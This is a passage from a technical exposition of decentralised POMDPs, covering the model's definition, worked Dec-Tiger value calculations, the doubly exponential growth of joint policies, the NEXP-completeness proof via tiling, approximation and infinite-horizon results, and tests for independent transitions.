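# Solving Dec-POMDPs: the formulations of Oliehoek and colleagues and the methods built on them

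## The Dec-POMDP model and how to value a joint policy

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team of agents with a shared goal but separate information. Each agent chooses its actions based only on its own observations. Their combined actions change a world that no agent sees in full, and the team as a whole receives a reward. The agents might be robots clearing rubbish from an office, sensors watching for an intruder, routers passing packets, or traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, where constant communication takes too many resources or is unavailable. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding in advance one plan per agent so that the plans together give the highest possible average reward.

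Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced the Dec-POMDP, a model of a team acting over many steps, in the early 2000s. It combines features of two older kinds of model. Economists, including Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, had analysed one-shot decisions by teams with divided information since the 1950s, and operations researchers had models of a single decision maker acting over many steps.

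*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016), a textbook of little more than a hundred pages, is the usual introduction to the subject. It presents several compact reformulations of the problem, which came from a number of research groups. Oliehoek and Amato warn in the preface that the selection leans towards methods they had worked on themselves.

### One agent: states, observations and beliefs

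The simplest ancestor of the Dec-POMDP is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent acts over a series of steps called stages. At each stage the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, which earns a reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent can therefore ignore the past, and its policy is a rule from states to actions, which may differ from stage to stage.

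A partially observable MDP (POMDP) hides the state. After each action the agent receives an observation, a signal that depends on the state but may be noisy or incomplete. It can still act well by keeping a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and revising it with Bayes' rule. If the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o, its new belief in state s′ is proportional to

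> Pr(o | a, s′) · Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over all states s.

An agent stands in front of two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Its belief in "tiger left" starts at 0.5. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97, whereas a growl from the right after the first would return it to 0.5. The order of the growls doesn't matter, and neither does anything else about the past that the belief leaves out. A POMDP policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and the agent can discard its record of what it heard, but agents in a team can't discard their records this way.

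### The components of a Dec-POMDP

Oliehoek and Amato define the model as a tuple, an ordered list of nine components:

- D, the set of n agents.
- S, a finite set of states.
- A, the set of joint actions. A joint action lists one individual action for each agent.
- T, the transition function, which gives Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O, the set of joint observations, each listing one individual observation per agent.
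- The observation function, which gives Pr(o | a, s′), the probability of joint observation o once joint action a has led to state s′.
- R, the reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a) to each state and joint action.
- h, the horizon, the number of stages at which the team acts.
- b₀, the initial distribution over states.

At each stage, the agents act, the team earns R(s, a), the state changes, and then each agent receives its own component of the joint observation. The agents have observed nothing before the first stage, so their first actions depend only on b₀. The transition and observation probabilities are the same at every stage.

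Definitions vary slightly, and the differences matter when someone copies a problem from one paper into another paper's solver. Some authors replace Oliehoek and Amato's horizon with a discount factor, a number that shrinks later rewards, which suits problems that never end. Others leave out b₀. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026), which studies large teams of interchangeable agents, keeps the horizon but folds the initial distribution into the transition function. It also drops the action from the observation function to simplify the exposition. That last change is not always harmless, because in many problems what an agent can perceive depends on what the team has just done.

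As Oliehoek and Amato point out, the standard tuple also doesn't specify what information each agent can act on. The same nine components describe a team whose members share every observation through free, instantaneous communication, and such a team amounts to a single agent. That problem is called a multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP. A Dec-POMDP adds the condition that each agent acts only on its own past actions and observations.

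### Dec-Tiger, a complete example

One small problem has served as a test case since 2003, when Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted the single-agent tiger problem for a team of two. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a tiger, behind the other a treasure, and the initial distribution gives each arrangement probability 0.5. At every stage each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. The reward depends on the joint action and on where the tiger is, and it makes no difference which agent does which part:

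| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, one opens right | +9 | −101 |

Listening costs 1 per agent. When one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team's reward is 9 if the door hides the treasure and −101 if it hides the tiger, including the cost of listening. When both open the same door, the reward is 20 for the treasure and −50 for the tiger. Opening different doors gives −100, the worst outcome when both agents open a door. One agent always finds the tiger, and the treasure behind the other door does not reduce the penalty.

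If both agents listen, the tiger stays put and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. Both are then right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, both are wrong with probability 0.0225, and they hear opposite sides with probability 0.255. If either agent opens a door, the problem resets. The tiger moves behind a door chosen at random, and each agent hears left or right with equal probability, wherever the tiger is. Play continues until the horizon, so a team can find the treasure more than once. The agents don't observe the reset, so an agent that listened while its partner opened a door hears a growl as usual and cannot tell that it gives no information about the tiger's position.

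Dec-Tiger is available as a short text file in the format of the MADP Toolbox, a software library that Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues describe in *The MADP Toolbox*, using this problem as an example. The part of the file they print specifies a uniform start and a discount of 1 (no discounting), but no horizon, which the user chooses when solving. The observation rows for "tiger right" are worth checking when entering the numbers by hand. The toolbox file correctly gives a probability of 0.0225 that both agents hear left when the tiger is on the right, but Karabulut and Braun print 0.7225, both in their table and in their copy of the file. With that error, the growls have the same distribution wherever the tiger is, so listening is useless and the best a team can do is listen at every stage, for a reward of −2 each time. A solver that returns −6 for three stages of Dec-Tiger has probably read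 the wrong rows.

Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table, in which there is no penalty for jointly opening the right-hand door when the tiger is behind it. The table above is their first, which is the standard one.

### Who knows what, and when

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes two phases. A central planner computes the policies off-line using the full model, and the agents then only execute them on-line. During execution, an agent knows the joint policy, its own past actions and its own observations. It therefore knows what its partner would do after any given growl, but not which growl its partner heard. The planner needs the true probabilities and rewards from the start. If these are unknown, the problem becomes one of learning.

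A less obvious assumption is that the agents in a Dec-POMDP do not observe the reward as they act, and they need not learn it even at the end. Oliehoek and Amato's reason is that a reward can carry information about the state, and all of an agent's information should come through its observations. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that saw a reward of −101 after opening the left door would know that the tiger had been behind it, that its partner had been listening, and that the problem had just reset. A designer who wants agents to see their rewards should include them in the observations. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, instead write that agents are aware of their own observations and reward. Their formal policies depend only on actions and observations, however, so their results also hold when agents do not observe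 rewards.

The tuple has no separate component for communication, but agents can still signal through the world. For example, if one agent has an action "mark the blackboard" and another has an observation "mark on the blackboard", the planner will use this channel if doing so raises the expected reward. Dec-Tiger allows almost no such signalling, because agents can learn only by listening, and opening a door just makes the growls uninformative.

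### Why an agent needs its whole history

In a POMDP the agent updates its belief from its own action and observation. An agent in a team cannot do the same, because the transition and observation functions depend on the joint action and it knows only its own part. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times can assign probability 0.97 to the left door only if its partner also listened both times. If the partner had opened a door at the second stage, the second growl would carry no information and the tiger would be equally likely to be behind either door.

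Even if an agent knows what its partner has been doing, a belief over states is not enough for it to choose an action. Suppose both agents listen once and the first hears the tiger on the left. Its belief in "tiger left" is then 0.85. If its partner were certain to open the same door, opening the right-hand door would have an expected reward of 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5. But the partner acts on the growl it heard, which came from the right with probability 0.255. If each agent opens the door away from the growl it heard, the expected reward is −12.175. The first agent's belief is 0.85 in both cases, and the expected rewards differ only because of what the partner heard and how it responds.

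Nair and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that if the policies of all the other agents are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' observation histories as well as the state of the world. A belief over this hidden state is well defined only for particular policies of the other agents, and those policies are what the planner is trying to find. The planner can use such a belief to work out, for example, which policy would suit agent 1 best if agent 2 behaved in a certain way. But the belief cannot replace the agent's history, because it depends on the other agents' policies.

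In general, a policy in a Dec-POMDP maps an agent's action-observation history, the sequence of everything it has done and observed, to an action. Dec-Tiger has three actions and two observations, so each agent has 36 possible histories after two stages. A deterministic policy never randomises, so an agent following one can work out its past actions from its observations. It therefore needs only the observation history, which reduces the 36 histories to four. A deterministic policy can be represented as a tree in which each node holds the action to take on reaching it and each branch stands for an observation.

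When the horizon is finite, agents can do as well with deterministic policies as with randomised ones. An agent with perfect memory that randomises as it goes along is equivalent to one that picks a deterministic policy at random at the start. If all the agents randomise independently, the value of their joint policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic joint policies, so at least one of them is as good as the randomised policy. Aras and Dutech state this result as a theorem and credit the proof to Nair and colleagues. The argument depends on the agents sharing a reward. If each agent has its own reward, there is in general no best joint policy, and the equilibria used instead may require randomising.

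### Valuing a joint policy

A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent. Its value V(π) is the expected total of the rewards over all h stages, given the initial distribution b₀. The planner can compute it exactly by working backwards from the last stage. Write ō for a joint observation history, one history per agent, and π(ō) for the joint action that results when each agent looks up its own part of ō in its own policy. At the last stage only the immediate reward counts:

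> V(s, ō) = R(s, π(ō)).

At every earlier stage the value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

> V(s, ō) = R(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′) · V(s′, ō·o), where a = π(ō).

The sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o, and ō·o is the history ō with o added to the end. V(π) is the average of V(s, empty history) over the initial states, weighted by b₀(s). Nair and colleagues used the two-agent version of this recursion, and Karabulut and Braun still use the same one in 2026. The recursion works because, under a fixed joint policy, each pair of a state and a joint history leads to the next with known probabilities, so the rewards can be added up along the way. The computation uses both the state and every agent's history, information that no agent has at run time. The planner can use them because it averages over all the cases that could arise.

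In two-stage Dec-Tiger, the most cautious joint policy is for both agents to listen at both stages. The reward is −2 at each stage, so the policy's value is −4.

Now suppose each agent listens first and then opens the door away from the growl it heard. If the tiger is on the left, both agents hear it there with probability 0.7225, open the right door, and earn the team 20. With probability 0.0225 both hear it on the right and open the left door together, for −50. With probability 0.255 they hear different things and open different doors, for −100. The expected reward at the second stage is therefore 14.45 − 1.125 − 25.5 = −12.175. Adding −2 for the first stage gives V(tiger left, empty history) = −14.175. By symmetry, the value is the same when the tiger is on the right, so the value of the joint policy is −14.175. No two-stage joint policy has a value above −4.

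A third stage allows something better. Let both agents listen twice, and at the third stage let each open a door only if its two growls agreed, listening once more if they did not. Suppose again that the tiger is on the left, and consider the second stage, where each agent has heard one growl. The recursion gives three different values there:

- If both heard left, the value from here on is 14.7. Each agent needs just one more correct growl to open the right door.
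- If they heard different sides, it is −10.775.
- If both heard right, it is −30.325, since any agent that now opens a door will open the wrong one.

These cases have probabilities 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225, so the expected value from the second stage on is 10.621 − 2.748 − 0.682 = 7.19. The first listen has a reward of −2, which brings the total to 5.19. This is the optimal value for h = 3, and Aras and Dutech report the same figure.

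Since every earlier stage earns −2 under both policies, the difference between −14.175 and 5.19 comes from the last stage. Set side by side, the last stages look like this (each contribution is probability times reward, with the tiger on either side):

| What happens at the last stage | Reward | h = 2: probability | h = 2: contribution | h = 3: probability | h = 3: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
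| Both open the treasure door | +20 | 0.7225 | +14.45 | 0.5220 | +10.44 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 | 0.0225 | −1.13 | 0.0005 | −0.03 |
| They open different doors | −100 | 0.2550 | −25.50 | 0.0325 | −3.25 |
| One finds the treasure, one listens | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3685 | +3.32 |
| One finds the tiger, one listens | −101 | 0 | 0 | 0.0115 | −1.16 |
| Both listen | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0650 | −0.13 |
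| Last stage in total | | | −12.18 | | +9.19 |
| Earlier listening | | | −2.00 | | −4.00 |
| Value of the joint policy | | | −14.18 | | +5.19 |

The three-stage team finds the treasure together less often than the two-stage team, but it scores higher because it opens different doors less often (third row). That chance falls from about one in four to about one in thirty, which saves more than 22 points. When an agent's two growls agree, its partner is more likely to have heard the same. An agent in doubt listens, and the team still earns 9 if its partner opens the treasure door. In the two-stage team, each agent opens a door whatever it hears. That policy would do as well as listening a second time only if the penalty for opening different doors fell from 100 to about 60. Two agents that could share what they heard before acting would never open different doors.

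A longer horizon does not always help, since the best value at h = 4 is 4.80, slightly lower than at h = 3. The same recursion gives this value as −6 for listening three times plus 10.80 for the last stage, where each agent opens a door only if all three of its growls agreed. The third growl raises the value of the last stage by 1.61, but listening for it reduces the reward by 2. The team listens anyway because it must play the extra stage, and listening loses the least reward there.

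Good policies for Dec-Tiger repeat themselves. A team that finishes its three-stage routine can start it again and ignore everything it heard before, because from its point of view the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either door. Two rounds are worth 10.38, three are worth 15.57 and four are worth 20.76. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) reports a solver that reaches the same values for 6, 9 and 12 stages. Its best result for 100 stages is 170.91, which equals the total value of 32 rounds of three stages and one round of four.

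### How many joint policies there are

Since a deterministic optimum exists and the recursion values any joint policy exactly, there is an obvious method: list every joint policy, value each one and keep the best. The trouble is the length of the list. A policy tree has one node for each observation history. For an agent with |O| possible observations that makes 1 + |O| + |O|² + … up to |O|^(h−1), which equals (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1) nodes. Each node can hold any of the agent's |A| actions. If n agents all have |A| actions and |O| observations, the number of joint policies is

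> |A| raised to the power n · (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1).

The horizon sits in an exponent inside an exponent, so the count grows doubly exponentially with h. In Dec-Tiger, with two agents, three actions and two observations, it grows as follows:

| Horizon | Nodes per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
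| 6 | 63 | about 10³⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |

A computer that valued a million joint policies per second would finish the three-stage list in five seconds and the four-stage list in six and a half years. No machine could finish the six-stage list. Valuing a single joint policy takes little computation at short horizons. At h = 6, the recursion visits only 2,730 pairs of a state and a joint history. This work also grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the horizon, but not doubly exponentially.

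The number of states does not appear in the formula for the number of joint policies. It affects exhaustive search only through the time needed to value each policy, which grows in proportion to the number of states, as Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013) note in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*. A benchmark in which two robots collect rubbish has twice as many states as Dec-Tiger but the same number of joint policies, because its agents also have three actions and two observations each. Extra observations increase the count much more. A box-pushing benchmark with four actions and five observations per agent has about 17 million joint policies at h = 2 and about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ at h = 4. Dec-Tiger is much smaller and is completely specified by 36 transition probabilities, 18 rewards and 72 observation probabilities, yet at six stages it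 has some 10⁶⁰ joint policies. Bernstein and colleagues proved the problem complete for the class NEXP, so no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth on every Dec-POMDP unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

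## How hard Dec-POMDPs are to solve

A problem with many candidate solutions can still be easy. Twenty names can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, yet a computer sorts them instantly because it does not have to try every order. Similarly, a clever algorithm might find the best joint policy for six-stage Dec-Tiger without checking all 10⁶⁰ candidates. But complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, rules out an algorithm that is fast on every Dec-POMDP.

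Complexity theorists work with yes/no questions, so they put the problem this way: given a Dec-POMDP and a number K, is there a joint policy with a value of at least K? For three-stage Dec-Tiger, whose best value is 5.19, the answer is yes for K = 5 and no for K = 6. Anyone who can compute the best value can answer every such question, so finding the optimum is at least as hard. The size of the input is the number of characters it takes to write down the model, the horizon and K. Five classes of problem matter here:

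- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate, such as a filled-in timetable, that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, at most 2 raised to a fixed power of the input size.
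- NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time. The certificate may itself be exponentially long.

Each class contains the ones above it. P is provably smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP is smaller than NEXP, but this is unproven. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

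### The theorem and its condition on the horizon

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues extended the result in a 2002 journal version with the same title. Both versions require the horizon to be smaller than the number of states. Without that condition, the problem is still NEXP-hard because it includes all the short-horizon cases, but the proof that it is in NEXP no longer works.

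A long horizon takes very few characters to write. A Dec-Tiger file with a horizon of 1,000,000 is barely longer than one with a horizon of 10, but one agent's policy tree has 2^1,000,000 − 1 nodes, too many to write out in time exponential in the file's length. Bernstein and colleagues left open the exact complexity for unrestricted horizons.

Dec-Tiger has only two states, so taken literally the condition excludes every version longer than one stage. This doesn't matter when the horizon is modest. For example, adding 99 unreachable states to the 100-stage problem satisfies the condition without changing any joint policy's value, and the model stays a manageable size.

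Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem belongs to NEXP by using a joint policy as the certificate. Histories are shorter than the number of states, so a joint policy has at most exponentially many entries, and a machine can write it down in exponential time. Fixing the joint policy turns the team into a single agent that receives joint observations. The machine then computes a belief for each of the exponentially many joint observation sequences, adds up the expected rewards, and compares the total with K. For six-stage Dec-Tiger, the certificate is a list of 126 actions, which a computer can check almost instantly. An ordinary computer could solve the problem by exhaustive search, running the same check on every possible certificate.

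### How a tiling puzzle becomes a team problem

Bernstein and colleagues showed that the problem is NEXP-hard by translating tiling, which was already known to be NEXP-complete, into a Dec-POMDP. A tiling puzzle consists of an n-by-n board, a list of tile types, and lists of which pairs of types may sit side by side and which may sit one above the other. One particular type must go in the top left corner. The task is to decide whether the board can be filled without breaking these rules.

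Tiling is hard because n is written in binary. A board with n = 1,024 takes eleven binary digits to describe but has 1,048,576 cells, so a filled-in board is exponentially larger than the description of the problem. The translation has to produce a small Dec-POMDP whose joint policies encode whole boards.

For n = 1,024, the Dec-POMDP runs as follows. During the first 40 stages the agents have nothing to decide. At each stage a fair coin flip settles one binary digit of one of two positions on the board. Agent 1 observes only the 20 digits of the first position, and agent 2 only the 20 digits of the second. Each agent then names a tile type for its own position. The team's reward is 0 if the two tiles pass all of these checks, and −1 otherwise:

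- If the two positions are the same, the two tiles are the same.
- If the first position is the top left corner, the first tile is the required type.
- If the first position is directly to the left of the second, the two tiles may sit side by side.
- If the first position is directly above the second, the two tiles may sit one above the other.

The number of states must stay small, and there are 2⁴⁰ possible pairs of positions, so the state records only what is needed for the checks. To check whether the positions are equal, for example, corresponding digits are compared as they arrive, and the state records only whether any pair has differed. Similar small counters detect the corner and the two kinds of neighbour. The number of states therefore grows only polynomially with the number of digits in n.

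An agent's choice of tile depends only on the 20 digits it has observed, so its policy assigns a tile to every cell and is therefore a complete board. If a valid tiling exists, both agents can follow it and lose nothing, which gives a value of 0. Conversely, a joint policy with value 0 must pass the checks for every pair of positions, because every pair can occur. The check on equal positions forces the two agents to use the same board, and the other checks make that board valid. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some joint policy has a value of at least 0.

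The construction depends on each agent seeing only one position. A single agent that saw both could name different tiles for the same cell, one when the other position is to its right and another when the other position is below it. Its answers could then pass every check without forming one consistent board.

### When the agents' observations together reveal the state

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always determine the state. Dec-Tiger is not a Dec-MDP, because even when both agents hear a growl from the left, there is a 3% chance that the tiger is on the right. Dec-MDPs might seem easier to solve, since nothing is hidden from the team as a whole.

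The tiling construction does not prove that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete, because neither agent observes whether the two positions are equal or adjacent. The conference paper adds a third agent that observes the whole state but has only one action and can't pass on what it observes. The three agents then jointly observe the state and the problem is otherwise unchanged, which proves that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are NEXP-complete. For two agents, Bernstein and colleagues proved only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

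The 2002 journal version closes that gap, and two agents turn out to be enough. The difficulty is that agents that knew how their positions were related before choosing tiles could adapt their answers. Bernstein and colleagues therefore arrange the stages so that this information appears only afterwards:

1. Select: chance picks one digit of each position and fixes its value. The state stores these digits, and each agent observes the stored digit of the other agent's position.
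2. Generate: each agent observes its own position digit by digit. The state does not keep the other digits.
3. Query: each agent names a tile.
4. Echo: each agent repeats its position digit by digit. The team loses 1 whenever an agent gets its stored digit wrong, and the state tracks how the repeated positions are related.
5. Test: the team loses 1 if the tiles break a rule that applies to the two positions.

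An agent doesn't know which digit of its position is stored. On the 1,024-by-1,024 board, misreporting any digit lowers the team's reward by 1 with probability 1/20, so a joint policy with value 0 must repeat every position truthfully.

An agent can still sometimes tell that its partner's position differs from its own, because the stored digit it sees differs from the same digit of its own position. It could then name a tile that it would not otherwise name. The proof therefore uses only the cases in which the two digits agree. In those cases each agent must allow for its partner having the same position, so their answers must come from one shared board. These cases include a test of every rule, because neighbouring cells lie in the same row or column and so always have a digit in common.

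Better sensors therefore don't remove this worst-case difficulty, even if the team could work out the exact state by pooling its members' observations. Sharing those observations in time to act on them, as in an MPOMDP, would remove it.

### Comparison with one agent

Here is how the exact problems compare. The finite-horizon entries assume a horizon shorter than the number of states, and the infinite-horizon MDP entry assumes discounting.

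| Model | Finite horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Undecidable |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the finite-horizon results for one agent in 1987. Solving a finite-horizon POMDP needs only polynomial memory because the agent's best action after a given history does not depend on what it would have done after some other history. A planner can therefore explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, keep the value of each branch and reuse the rest of the memory.

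The planner has to choose the actions for all the agents' histories jointly, because one agent's best action depends on its partner's policy, and the partner's best policy depends on what the first agent does after its other histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1982 that a simple decision problem for two people with separate information is NP-complete.

The gap between PSPACE and NEXP limits what any reformulation can achieve. Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that no polynomial-time method can turn every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP of polynomial size unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are equal. A Dec-POMDP can be converted exactly into a single-agent problem, but that problem can be exponentially larger.

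The theorem holds for a fixed number of agents, even just two. Adding agents enlarges the input, because the reward table needs an entry for every joint action in every state. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have 9,765,625.

### Settling for a nearly optimal policy

Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, showed that approximation does not lower the complexity. Oliehoek and Amato state the result precisely: given a positive number ε, finding a joint policy π with

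> V(π) ≥ V(π*) − ε,

where π* is an optimal joint policy, is also NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, report the same for approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP.

The error ε is additive, so a joint policy's value may fall short of the optimal value by up to ε. With ε = 1, any joint policy with a value of at least 4.19 suffices for three-stage Dec-Tiger.

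The tiling construction shows why this tolerance doesn't help. On the 1,024 board, a joint policy that fails for a single pair of positions incurs a penalty of 1 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so its value is about −10⁻¹², and a planner with ε = 1 would accept it. Raising the penalty to 2⁴¹, which takes only 42 binary digits to write, makes every joint policy that fails anywhere worth −2 or less, while a valid tiling is still worth 0. A planner guaranteed to come within 1 of the optimum would then determine whether a valid tiling exists. The same adjustment works for any fixed ε.

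This argument requires rewards that can be made arbitrarily large. It does not show that it is hard to come within, for example, 1% of the full range of possible total rewards, because raising the penalty also widens that range. A designer who reports an ε should also give the scale of the rewards, since dividing every reward by 1,000 makes the same policy's shortfall 1,000 times smaller.

Under a relative guarantee, the policy's value is instead at least a fixed fraction of the best value. This guarantee makes sense only if rewards are never negative. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, for a single agent using policies without memory, a polynomial-time algorithm with such a guarantee would imply P = NP.

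A relative guarantee can mean little in Dec-Tiger. Adding 101 to every reward makes all rewards non-negative without changing the ranking of the policies. Over three stages, the optimal value becomes 308.19, and a team that always listens and never opens a door gets 297. That is 96% of the optimum, but the additive shortfall is still 11.19.

### Infinite horizons

When the horizon is infinite, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always stop and correctly answer whether there is a joint policy worth at least K. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this for POMDPs in 1999. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result also applies to Dec-POMDPs. It holds for two-agent Dec-MDPs too, because adding a second agent that observes the state but can't influence anything turns a POMDP into a Dec-MDP.

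The undecidability comes from the unlimited memory a policy may need. If an agent receives no useful observations, its policy is just a sequence of actions, each of which changes the hidden state at random. It is undecidable whether some sequence, of any length, brings the state to a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This is a classic result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read symbols and change state at random.

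Discounting makes approximation possible, because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward at stage t counts γ^t times its face value, with the first stage as stage 0. Let R_max and R_min be the highest and lowest possible rewards for one stage. The rewards from stage h onwards add at most γ^h · R_max/(1 − γ) and at least γ^h · R_min/(1 − γ). A joint policy that is optimal for the first h stages, followed by any actions at all, therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most the difference between these two amounts. That shortfall is no more than ε when

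> h ≥ log[(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))] / log(1/γ).

Oliehoek and Amato give the same formula with the largest absolute reward in place of R_max − R_min. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) does too, writing it as h = ⌈log_γ((1 − γ)ε/c)⌉, where c bounds the absolute value of every reward. This horizon keeps the total reward after the cut-off between −ε and ε. When rewards can be both positive and negative, the shortfall can still reach 2ε, because the optimal policy may gain ε after the cut-off while the truncated policy loses ε.

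In Dec-Tiger the rewards run from −101 to 20, so the difference is 121. For ε = 1 the formula gives:

| Discount factor | Stages needed | Nodes in one agent's policy tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 68 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.99 | 936 | about 6 × 10²⁸¹ |

Knowledge of the specific problem can reduce the number of stages a little. A Dec-Tiger team can always listen after the cut-off, for a reward of −2 per stage, so the difference falls from 121 to 22 and the number of stages from 68 to 52. A policy tree for 52 stages still has more than 4 × 10¹⁵ nodes. Truncation proves that an approximate solution is computable, but it is seldom a practical way to compute one. Practical methods for infinite horizons usually give each agent a small, fixed amount of memory instead.

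Truncation is consistent with undecidability. A planner can compute the best value to within 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and these bounds will eventually show whether the value is above or below K, unless the two are equal. If they are equal, no level of precision will reveal it. Garrido-Merchán notes that for infinite-horizon POMDPs with undiscounted criteria, such as average reward per stage, even finding an ε-optimal policy is undecidable.

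### What the hardness results imply

No polynomial-time algorithm solves every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. This follows without any unproved assumption, because P and NEXP are provably different. MDPs have polynomial-time algorithms. Whether POMDPs do is an open question, since nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE.

If EXP differs from NEXP, no single-exponential algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato go further, writing that under this assumption solving a Dec-POMDP takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues say in their conference paper that doubly exponential time is "most likely" necessary, but in the journal version they claim only super-exponential time, which is what the assumption supports.

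For an input of size n, a running time of 2 to the power n^(log n) eventually exceeds every single-exponential bound but is far below the doubly exponential 2 to the power 2^n. At n = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2, the exponents are 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰²⁴. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm with the smaller running time. Exhaustive search takes doubly exponential time, but proving that no algorithm can be faster would require a stronger conjecture.

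Learning from experience does not avoid the problem either. Garrido-Merchán observes that the hardness of planning limits what any amount of data can achieve. Unlimited data can at best reveal the model, which still leaves the original planning problem to solve.

Suppose a learning algorithm could use random trials to find an ε-optimal joint policy for every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. A planner could then run it on a simulator built from the model, once for every possible sequence of random numbers, compute the exact value of each resulting joint policy and keep the best. This would solve the approximate problem in exponential time, so EXP would equal NEXP.

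The tiling problem would also be hard for a learner, because if both agents follow a board with one faulty pair of neighbours, the team incurs a penalty only about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. Learning methods can still be useful when planning is infeasible, but they can't offer a guarantee of this kind on every problem.

All these results are about the worst case over a family of problems, and a particular Dec-POMDP may be much easier. The tiling problem is hard because each agent must remember every digit it has observed and answer consistently across a million possible positions. A good Dec-Tiger policy, by contrast, just repeats its three-stage routine, and the model does not change as the horizon grows.

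Experiments support this. Seuken (2012) found in *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* that a method that keeps only a limited number of partial policies at each stage performs "surprisingly well" at long horizons, given the worst-case complexity. Peralez and colleagues report that their planner, which chooses the agents' decision rules one agent at a time, outperformed earlier ε-optimal solvers on standard benchmarks with two agents and with many. Both results are consistent with the theorem, since a benchmark contains only a handful of instances and the theorem allows any number of easy ones. Some easy cases also form recognisable classes. Goldman and Zilberstein identify types of Dec-POMDP whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P.

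## Checking whether a problem belongs to an easier class

A designer with a new Dec-POMDP should check whether it belongs to one of the easier classes before choosing a solver. Other kinds of structure don't change the worst case but still make many instances far easier to solve.

### Testing for independence

The tests start by splitting the state into local states, one per agent, so that s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid, where each robot's local state is its own position. Three conditions then matter:

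> Transitions: Pr(s′ | s, a) = the product over agents of Pr(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)
>
> Observations: Pr(o | a, s′) = the product over agents of Pr(oᵢ | aᵢ, sᵢ′)
>
> Rewards: R(s, a) = the sum over agents of Rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The transitions of a two-agent model are independent if they pass two tests. First, for each agent, summing Pr(s′ | s, a) over the partner's next local states must give a result that does not depend on the partner's current state or action. Second, the product of the two agents' results must equal the original table. A model in which a gust of wind pushes both robots at once can pass the first test and fail the second. The same tests work for observations.

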